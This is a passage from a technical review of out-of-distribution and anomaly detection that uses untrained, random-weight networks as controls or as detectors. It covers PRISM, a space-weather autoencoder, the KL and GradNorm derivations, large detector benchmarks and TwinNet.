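In a larger test, the researchers altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the features of the whole set moved. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. The table gives the distances at the strongest level of each change. For the last column, the researchers replaced three quarters of the photographs with images from other datasets. Distances are comparable only within a row, because each network has its own scale.

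| Network | Blur | Noise | Changed colours and brightness | Images from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 40.67 | 41.09 | 28.16 | 89.63 |
| SwAV, trained | 10.66 | 3.41 | 7.37 | 17.50 |
| VGG, random | 0.84 | 0.07 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Swin, random | 3.05 | 0.16 | 459.22 | 32.77 |
| ViT, random | 1.20 | 0.04 | 229.07 | 19.90 |

Replacing images changed the features of both trained networks the most, whereas the random networks' features changed most when colours and brightness were altered, at least eleven times as much as when images were replaced. The random features moved steadily further as the share of replaced images rose, but this is weak evidence that they respond to subject matter, because images from another dataset also tend to differ in colour and style.

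The random networks barely reacted to noise, although noise shifted detection scores in Yang and colleagues' test. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so neither gives a general ranking of the changes an untrained network can detect. Results also depend on the random draw of the weights. Over five draws, the standard deviation of the distance reached nearly half the average for random convolutional networks, while random transformers varied much less. A control that uses a single random network may therefore be misleading.

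A similar caution applies to brain research, where several studies had reported that untrained networks match the activity of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at least as well as trained ones. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined one such result of his own. The untrained network's advantage in correlation with the brain data fell from 0.030 to 0.005 after he subtracted each brain location's average response over the scanning session. Without that step, the comparison mostly reflected how strongly V1 responded overall to each image, which follows the image's contrast.

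When Leutenegger instead fitted a model to predict brain activity from each network's features, a baseline that used only luminance and local contrast beat every network, trained or not. An equally simple baseline would be useful alongside a random-weights control for OOD detection. If luminance and contrast alone detect unusual inputs as well as the untrained network does, the network's score is not evidence that its random layers contribute anything.

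### PRISM: random features with fitted statistics

*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an untrained network as the basis of a detector, PRISM, rather than only as a control. In anomaly detection, which is closely related to OOD detection, the familiar inputs are normal examples, such as intact products, and the unfamiliar ones are defects, frauds or faults.

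PRISM passes an input through layers with fixed random weights to get features $z$, and scores it by the Mahalanobis distance from the normal examples:

$$A(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of normal examples, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The method uses no gradient descent and leaves the network untrained, but the detector as a whole still learns from data because it estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from those examples.

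For tabular data, PRISM uses a single layer with 512 outputs. On 47 datasets, with half of each dataset's normal rows as reference data, its mean AUROC was 86.4%, the highest of fifteen methods. The next-best methods, including a trained network, scored 86.3%, and the differences between PRISM and the other leading methods were not statistically significant. A trained method had the highest mean area under the precision–recall curve, at 68.0% compared with PRISM's 65.9%.

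For images, PRISM uses five convolutional layers and computes a separate mean and covariance for each location. Yi and colleagues tested it on 27 categories of manufactured objects and textures from the MVTec AD and VisA collections. Its mean AUROC was 90.4% for detecting defective images and 96.4% for detecting defective pixels.

A high pixel AUROC is easier to achieve than it looks, because most pixels are far from any defect, and even a rough heat map ranks those correctly. On photographs of cashews, PRISM had a pixel AUROC of 99.0% but only 73.1% on a measure of how well it covered each defective region. The best detector with pretrained features did better overall, reaching 99.2% on images from MVTec AD and 98.2% on those from VisA, compared with 92.9% and 87.3% for PRISM.

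### How much the random network contributes

Another experiment from Yi and colleagues separates the contribution of the random network from that of the fitted statistics. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the raw table columns, without a network, gave an AUROC of 82.4%. Adding a random layer without its ReLU-like activation raised this to 83.2%, and including the activation raised it to 86.4%. So most of the performance above chance on tables comes from the statistics, and the random network adds four percentage points.

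A random linear layer can't add much, because in theory any invertible linear transformation leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The activation can help because it turns a difference in spread into a difference in mean. Suppose a Gaussian value has mean zero on both normal and abnormal inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs and 2 on abnormal ones. After a ReLU, the means are 0.40 and 0.80. The distance could already use the difference in spread without the activation, so adding the activation won't necessarily improve detection, but it did on most of the datasets.

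On images, the network contributes more. AUROC for detecting defective images was 77.7% with raw pixels, 87.9% with the random layers but no activation, and 90.4% with the full design. The random filters combine neighbouring pixels at several scales, so the features at each location include information about the surrounding texture. The fitted covariance matters even more. When Yi and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance from the mean, AUROC on the same features fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

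As a control, they also ran six detectors with randomly weighted networks in place of the usual pretrained ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting defective images, averaged over the 27 categories.

| Detector | How it scores an image | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Distance to similar normal images and patches | 79.8% | 60.8% |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each location | 94.0% | 79.5% |
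| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored normal patch | 97.0% | 76.6% |
| WinCLIP+ | Comparison with text descriptions and normal images | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| AnomalyDINO | Distance to the nearest normal patch | 98.3% | 77.3% |
| SubspaceAD | Distance from the main directions of normal patches | 98.8% | 68.5% |

Pretraining adds between 14 and 30 points, but every detector stays above chance without it. PaDiM scores images much as PRISM does, yet with random weights it trails PRISM by eleven points. The random-weight control therefore measures the value of training only for the design being tested. A design chosen to work well after training may work poorly with random weights, and the control would then understate what is possible without training.

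PRISM's success is consistent with the near-chance results on ImageNet-OOD. A scratch on a metal part changes the texture at a place where normal parts always look alike, but a photograph of a new kind of object may have the same textures and colours as familiar photographs, so random features have little to detect.

### A trained detector that lost to its untrained copy

The space-weather study *PISCES* had a less reassuring result. Its detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The input is an hour of solar-wind measurements, with seven quantities recorded every minute. The novelty score is mainly the reconstruction error, because a network trained mostly on quiet solar wind should reconstruct shocks and eruptions badly.

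The researchers trained on data from 2005 to 2015 and tested on data from 2018 to 2024. They measured average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged hours that belong to a catalogued event, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. Since about 11.9% of the test windows belong to events, a random score would have an average precision of about 0.119.

Four copies of the network with random weights had a mean average precision of 0.337, compared with 0.306 for eleven trained runs. Ten of the eleven trained runs scored below the random-weight mean. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.054$). It is clearer among eight trained runs with a common history ($p = 0.008$), but that result depends on leaving out the other three.

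The untrained network won even though its output was almost zero. In the two runs that the researchers checked, the output had less than 0.5% of the energy of the input. The reconstruction error is the average of $(x - \hat{x})^2$, where $x$ is the input and $\hat{x}$ the output, so it is close to the average of $x^2$ when $\hat{x}$ is near zero. The researchers had rescaled each measurement to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, so the untrained detector measured how far the solar wind was from its usual values, with almost no contribution from the network. Computing the average of $x^2$ directly gave an average precision of 0.341.

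The trained network did worse because its skip connections, which carry detail from the early layers straight to the late ones, let it partly reconstruct even unusual events. When the researchers weakened these connections after training, by an amount chosen on validation data, the mean of the trained runs rose to 0.376, and all eleven scored above the untrained mean. The untrained runs hardly changed. But the researchers designed this step after looking at the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

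Trained runs also detected 20.1% of events at their chosen alarm thresholds, compared with 10.3% for the untrained runs. But they raised 2.6 times as many separate alarms, and the untrained runs did better after adjusting for the number and length of alarms.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors, even without a lenient scoring rule that credits a detector with a whole anomaly once it flags any point in it. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses the absolute value of the input as its baseline, and argues that complex models are unnecessary when this baseline scores highly. Such simple scores do well on sensor data partly because the anomalies there are often extreme values.

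### What a comparison with the initialisation removes

As with fine-tuned text models, displacement discards any response that training leaves unchanged. Suppose a network trained on daytime photographs has a brightness feature whose value, both before and after training, is 0.6 on a typical day photograph and 0.2 on a night one. A detector that compares trained features with their average on the training data can use this gap to flag the night photograph. The feature's displacement is zero on both photographs, so it can't help tell them apart.

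The same can happen when a detector subtracts one novelty score from another. In the invented scores below, a higher number means more novel.

| Input | Trained network | Untrained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact metal part (familiar) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Scratched metal part (unfamiliar) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Detailed photograph (familiar) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain house number (unfamiliar) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

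The trained score alone detects the scratch, but subtracting the untrained score hides it. For the photographs, the trained score ranks the plain house number as more familiar, a mistake RND also makes with simple images. Subtracting the untrained score corrects this ranking, because the untrained score has the same bias towards plain images.

An experiment with PRISM removed a low-level signal in a different way and found that this can hurt or help detection. Instance normalisation rescales each input's features to a common mean and spread, which discards their overall size. On tables, where an unusually large value is often the anomaly, adding it to a version of PRISM without normalisation lowered AUROC from 86.2% to 80.5%. On images, it raised AUROC from 82.0% to 83.3%. For tables, Yi and colleagues chose to apply instance normalisation to half of the features and a normalisation that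 preserves size to the other half, which reached 86.4%.

A developer could also keep the untrained network's score as a separate signal instead of subtracting it. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* recommends using random and trained features together because they respond to different faults. When the researchers gradually mixed faulty generated faces into a set of real ones, random features changed most for odd colours and trained features changed most for malformed faces.

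## Comparison with detectors based on confidence

In the simplest case, a classifier's outputs before training add nothing to a confidence-based detector. If the untrained classifier gives every class about the same probability, measuring how far training has moved the probabilities ranks inputs as the trained classifier's entropy does.

### When the comparison reduces to confidence

Write $p$ for the trained classifier's probabilities on an input and $q$ for the same network's probabilities before training. A standard measure of how far $p$ lies from $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

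$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

If $q_k = 1/K$ for every class, this becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \log K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log p_k = \log K - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. A large divergence counts as a sign of familiarity, so the novelty score is $H(p) - \log K$. Subtracting the same constant from every score changes no ranking, so the AUROC is identical to that of entropy.

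If a trained classifier with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50. Since $\log 10$ is 2.30, the divergence is 1.80. If the probabilities are instead 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others, the entropy is 1.68 and the divergence is 0.63. The first input is more familiar by both scores.

Displacement, as defined earlier, uses Euclidean distance instead. If the untrained network's output is uniform over the $K$ classes, the squared distance is $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1/K$, which gives distances of 0.85 and 0.47 in the two examples. Euclidean distance can rank some inputs differently from entropy, but only because it weighs the same trained probabilities differently.

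Logits behave similarly if the initial ones are small. Write $z_T$ for the trained logits and $z_0$ for the initial ones. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert z_T\rVert - \lVert z_0\rVert \;\le\; \lVert z_T - z_0\rVert \;\le\; \lVert z_T\rVert + \lVert z_0\rVert.$$

If the trained logits have a length of 10 and the initial ones 0.5, the displacement lies between 9.5 and 10.5. For two inputs whose initial logits have length 0.5, ranking by displacement can reverse the order given by trained length only if the trained lengths differ by less than 1. Displacement is then nearly the same as the length of the trained logits, which anyone can compute without the initial weights.

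### Untrained outputs that are far from uniform

These reductions fail when the initial outputs are large or uneven, as they often are. If every layer uses He initialisation, inputs with a standard deviation of 1 give initial logits with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A vector of ten such logits has a length of about 4.5, which is not negligible next to a trained length of 10. Larger inputs give larger initial logits. The initial probabilities can also be very uneven, as in Pellegrino and colleagues' untrained ResNet-50.

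Uneven initial predictions do not by themselves make the comparison informative. Suppose the untrained network gives "frog" a probability of 0.55 and each of the other nine classes 0.05, whatever the photograph. After training, a photograph that the classifier labels "frog" with a probability of 0.91 has a divergence of 0.31, while one that it labels "ship" with the same probability has a divergence of 2.47. The classifier is equally confident about both, and the divergence is lower for the first only because the random weights happened to favour "frog". The detector would therefore wrongly flag familiar photographs of frogs as out-of-distribution.

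Subtracting the initial outputs can help only if they vary between inputs and that variation hides a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in image classifiers. The closest evidence comes from Kobayashi and colleagues' ensembles, where subtracting each member's initial output made detection worse in small networks and hardly changed it in a large one.

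### GradNorm: distance from uniform times feature size

GradNorm, a well-known detector, already compares a classifier's output with the uniform distribution, but it does not use the initialisation. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), who are not the group that developed Feature Space Singularity, introduced it in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm measures how much a training step towards uniform probabilities would change the network's weights. The change should be larger on familiar inputs, because the trained network's probabilities on those inputs are further from uniform.

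GradNorm starts from $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p)$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. This reverses the order of the two distributions in the earlier derivation, so it does not equal $\log K$ minus the entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k.$$

The reversed divergence depends heavily on the smallest probabilities. For example, one output might give 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, while a second splits almost evenly between two classes, with 0.0001 for each of the other eight. The first is more familiar by entropy, which is lower (0.50 against 0.70), but the second is more familiar by the reversed divergence, which is higher (5.20 against 1.85).

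The detector uses the gradient of this divergence rather than its value. If $h$ is the list of features that enter the last layer, the derivative with respect to the weight from feature $j$ to logit $k$ is $(p_k - 1/K)\,h_j$. Adding up the absolute values gives the score:

$$\Bigl(\sum_j |h_j|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\bigr|\Bigr).$$

The first factor is the sum of the absolute feature values, which is a version of the feature norm. The second is the displacement of the probabilities from a uniform start, measured with absolute values instead of squares. With a top probability of 0.91 and nine others of 0.01, the second factor is 0.81 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.62. If the first factor is 50, the score is 50 × 1.62 = 81.

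On a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 86.3% over four OOD datasets, compared with 82.7% for energy and 79.3% for maximum softmax probability. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 62.0%, so using features does not guarantee an improvement over confidence. On DenseNet-121, GradNorm's lead over energy shrank to less than a point (88.1% against 87.3%). When Huang and colleagues used the gradient for all the layers of the first network, GradNorm's AUROC fell to 81.1%.

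Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, doubt that gradients contribute anything. They used handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested all six pairings of one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 90.6%, while its second factor, which uses only the probabilities, reached 93.5% by itself. Another score, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, reached 93.3%. It equals $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, so it ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean displacement of the probabilities from a uniform start does. Displacement would therefore also have reached 93.3% if the untrained networks had given every class equal probability.

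The results varied by six to nine points between pairings, so the differences between these averages are not decisive. The differences also conflict with the ImageNet results of Huang and colleagues, who found the gradient more effective than the divergence. If the feature norm accounts for that gain, the gain is unreliable, because Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar photographs often have larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs.

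Igoe and colleagues also examined an earlier gradient method based on the opposite intuition, that a novel input requires a large change to the network because the early layers have not learned to extract its features. If so, gradients from those layers should improve detection. In the experiments, including them improved AUROC by about a point at best and sometimes reduced it.

### Where a gain over confidence could come from

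When the untrained network's outputs are close to uniform, comparing the trained network with it can beat confidence only by using something other than the class outputs. Feature Space Singularity uses inner features, and BLOOD uses sensitivity to small changes.

Another option is to use a separate random network as the target, as in RND. The target's outputs do not depend on the classes, so RND's error cannot simply reproduce the classifier's overconfidence, but RND makes other mistakes on plain images.

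The table compares the main methods. A "pass" means running an input through a whole network once.

| Method | Access needed | Extra training | Cost per input | Class labels | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy, energy | Class outputs | None | One pass | Used to train the classifier | Unfamiliar inputs that resemble one class; familiar inputs that are hard to classify |
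| GradNorm | Class outputs and last features | None | One pass | Used to train the classifier | As for confidence, plus unfamiliar inputs with large features |
| Displacement of outputs | Initial and final weights | None | Two passes | Used to train the classifier | As for confidence if the start is near uniform; extreme inputs |
| Displacement of features | Initial and final weights | None | Two passes | Only if the task uses them | A badly chosen layer; unfamiliar inputs that share features with familiar ones |
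| Distance from $F^*$ | Final weights; OOD examples for tuning | None | One pass, plus a gradient and another pass to alter the input | Used to train the classifier | Unfamiliar inputs with large features |
| BLOOD | Final weights | None | One pass, plus 50 random draws for each layer step | Used to train the classifier | New classes from the same source |
| Likelihood ratio | Fine-tuned and base language models | None | Two passes | None | Differences in length; text that both models find unlikely |
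| RND | Training inputs | One predictor | Two passes, in addition to the classifier's | None | Plain or blurred images |
| Deep ensemble | Training data | Several classifiers | One pass per member | Used to train every member | Inputs on which all members make the same mistake |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features of the training data | None, but needs means and a covariance | One pass, plus distances to the class averages | Usually, for the class averages | Features of unusual length |

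Besides the number of passes, detectors differ in how much arithmetic they need after the classifier has run. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) estimate that, with $C$ classes and $D$ features, a Mahalanobis detector needs about $CD^2$ operations and their own detector needs about $CD$. Their detector measures how much an input would add to the diversity of each class's training features. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the Mahalanobis detector needs about 4.2 billion operations and theirs about 2 million.

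A detector that uses one covariance matrix for all classes needs only about 6 million operations, fewer than the larger figure suggests, because it can transform the features once and then measure ordinary distances. Displacement requires a second pass through ResNet-50, which takes about four billion operations. The need for training data may also be less of an obstacle, since Pasarkar and Dieng's detector performed about as well with 1% of the data as with all of it.

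### Twenty-one detectors on 56 networks

Researchers first test most detectors on a few networks trained in a standard way. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how far such results carry over to other training methods. They applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Some had trained on heavily altered images, some had first learned features without labels, and others had trained on images designed to fool them. The eight OOD datasets ranged from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

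No detector was best on every network. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular combination of network and detector explained 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the level the original training method reaches, and then declined slightly. One network with an accuracy of 80.9% had an average AUROC of 74.3%, while another with 77.6% reached 89.7%.

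Maximum softmax probability ranked poorly on average, partly because it is low for difficult inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the network had classified the familiar photographs correctly, but 67.7% when it had misclassified them. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers, scored 89.7% in both cases.

SCALE, which rescales the features and computes a score from the resulting logits, nevertheless had the best average rank. Output-based detection can therefore work well, but SCALE's performance varied widely between networks. GradNorm was one of the weaker detectors overall and did close to its best on the network trained with the original method. Krumpl and colleagues take such a pattern as a sign that researchers have tuned their detectors to that kind of network.

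### The study across representations and training methods

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the network design. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13 image networks that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on pretrained vision transformers that they fine-tuned. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with five random seeds for each setting. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

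Their main measure is based on the errors that remain among the accepted inputs as the threshold varies, so their figures are not comparable with AUROC. They used statistical tests to find groups of scores that were indistinguishable from the best, rather than naming a single winner.

Scores based on probabilities were best at finding the classifier's mistakes. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did best on near-OOD data. For larger shifts, scores based on where an input's features lie relative to the class averages or decision boundaries became more competitive. On the transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions of the training features.

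Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to how tightly the trained features of each class cluster. Using eight measurements of this geometry on VGG-13, they built a tool that recommends about eight of the 22 scores for a new network. On ResNet-18, the best recommended score fell short of the best possible choice by 55% to 80% less than the strongest single fixed score did. Some of this improvement comes from having about eight scores to choose from, since a random shortlist of the same size reduced the shortfall by 30% to 61%. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the random shortlist did about as well as the recommended one.

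Feature displacement also depends on where training puts familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so its performance would probably vary between networks too. A good result on one classifier would be weak evidence that the method works on others.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Neither study includes RND or any comparison with a network's own initialisation. OpenOOD v1.5, whose software Krumpl and colleagues used, does not appear to include them either, and they do not appear to be among the eleven detectors that Pasarkar and Dieng compare with their own. GradNorm is the most similar method in both large studies, but it measures distance from a uniform output rather than from the untrained network's output.

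These benchmarks therefore cannot show whether displacement or distillation error would outperform a confidence score on modern classifiers. Comparing figures from separate papers does not answer the question either, because changing the training method alone can change the average AUROC of the same network design by 15 points.

In one of Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks, the filters that combine neighbouring positions in the image kept their random weights while training adjusted the rest of the network. Its accuracy was 74.9% and its average AUROC was 79.8%. The five other networks with accuracies within 0.3 points of this had average AUROCs between 85.6% and 88.5%. A single network is not enough to show that the random filters caused the gap. The detectors also used only the network's final state, so the result is not evidence for or against comparing a network with its initialisation.

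### TwinNet and Random Prior

The master's thesis *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection* (Cottier, 2020) tested methods that use random networks against maximum softmax probability. The classifiers were Wide ResNets trained on half the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, with ten random class splits per dataset. The OOD images came from the remaining classes or from other datasets, including random noise.

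The thesis's new method, TwinNet, combines a trained network with a random one of the same design. Both process the image together. Each ReLU in the random network passes on a value only if the corresponding value in the *trained* network is positive:

$$h_{\text{random}} \mapsto h_{\text{random}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_{\text{trained}} > 0].$$

Training then adjusts only the random network's last layer. In an early test on CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 17%. Also copying the trained network's batch normalisation parameters raised the accuracy to 95%, although most of the weights were still random. The pattern of active units evidently encodes much of what the trained network has learned.

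For OOD detection, Cottier averaged the probabilities of eight such networks and used the maximum as the score. Random Prior, the method from *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, uses the distillation error, as RND does. The table gives AUROC.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Maximum softmax probability | TwinNet | Random Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other datasets | 88.4% | 86.8% | 50.3% |
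| CIFAR-10 | Remaining classes | 82.9% | 83.5% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Other datasets | 79.5% | 78.7% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-100 | Remaining classes | 76.3% | 74.7% | Not tested |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other datasets | 67.4% | 53.8% | Not tested |
| Tiny ImageNet | Remaining classes | 72.6% | 64.5% | Not tested |

TwinNet beat the ordinary classifier only on the remaining classes of CIFAR-10, and by less than a point. It also took 544 milliseconds to process 100 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 11 for the classifier, though running its eight networks in parallel would narrow the difference. But TwinNet does not measure how far apart the random and trained networks are. Its score is a confidence score from networks that copy the trained network's pattern of active units. Its poor results are therefore evidence against adding random weights to a confidence-based detector, but not evidence about displacement.

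The thesis also shows that benchmark results can easily be misleading. Cottier developed TwinNet using artificially altered training images as OOD data, and the ensemble of eight did slightly better on those images than the ordinary classifier (86.4% against 85.8%). The advantage mostly disappeared on the real test data. The method of resizing images can also matter more than the choice of detector. For a simple statistical model of CIFAR-10's pixels, average precision rose from 40% to 77% when Cottier switched from a smooth resizing method to one that copies the nearest pixel. RND's results on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet could also be sensitive to resizing, because those images have to be shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

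Random Prior did no better than chance, so Cottier did not test it on the larger datasets. The thesis explains the failure using error distributions from the original paper. The error was low on the training images and much higher on everything else, including new photographs of the familiar classes. The predictor had more layers than its target and had apparently fitted the individual training images too closely. This problem is different from RND's bias towards plain images. A developer can check for it without OOD data by comparing the error on the training images with the error on new images of the same classes.
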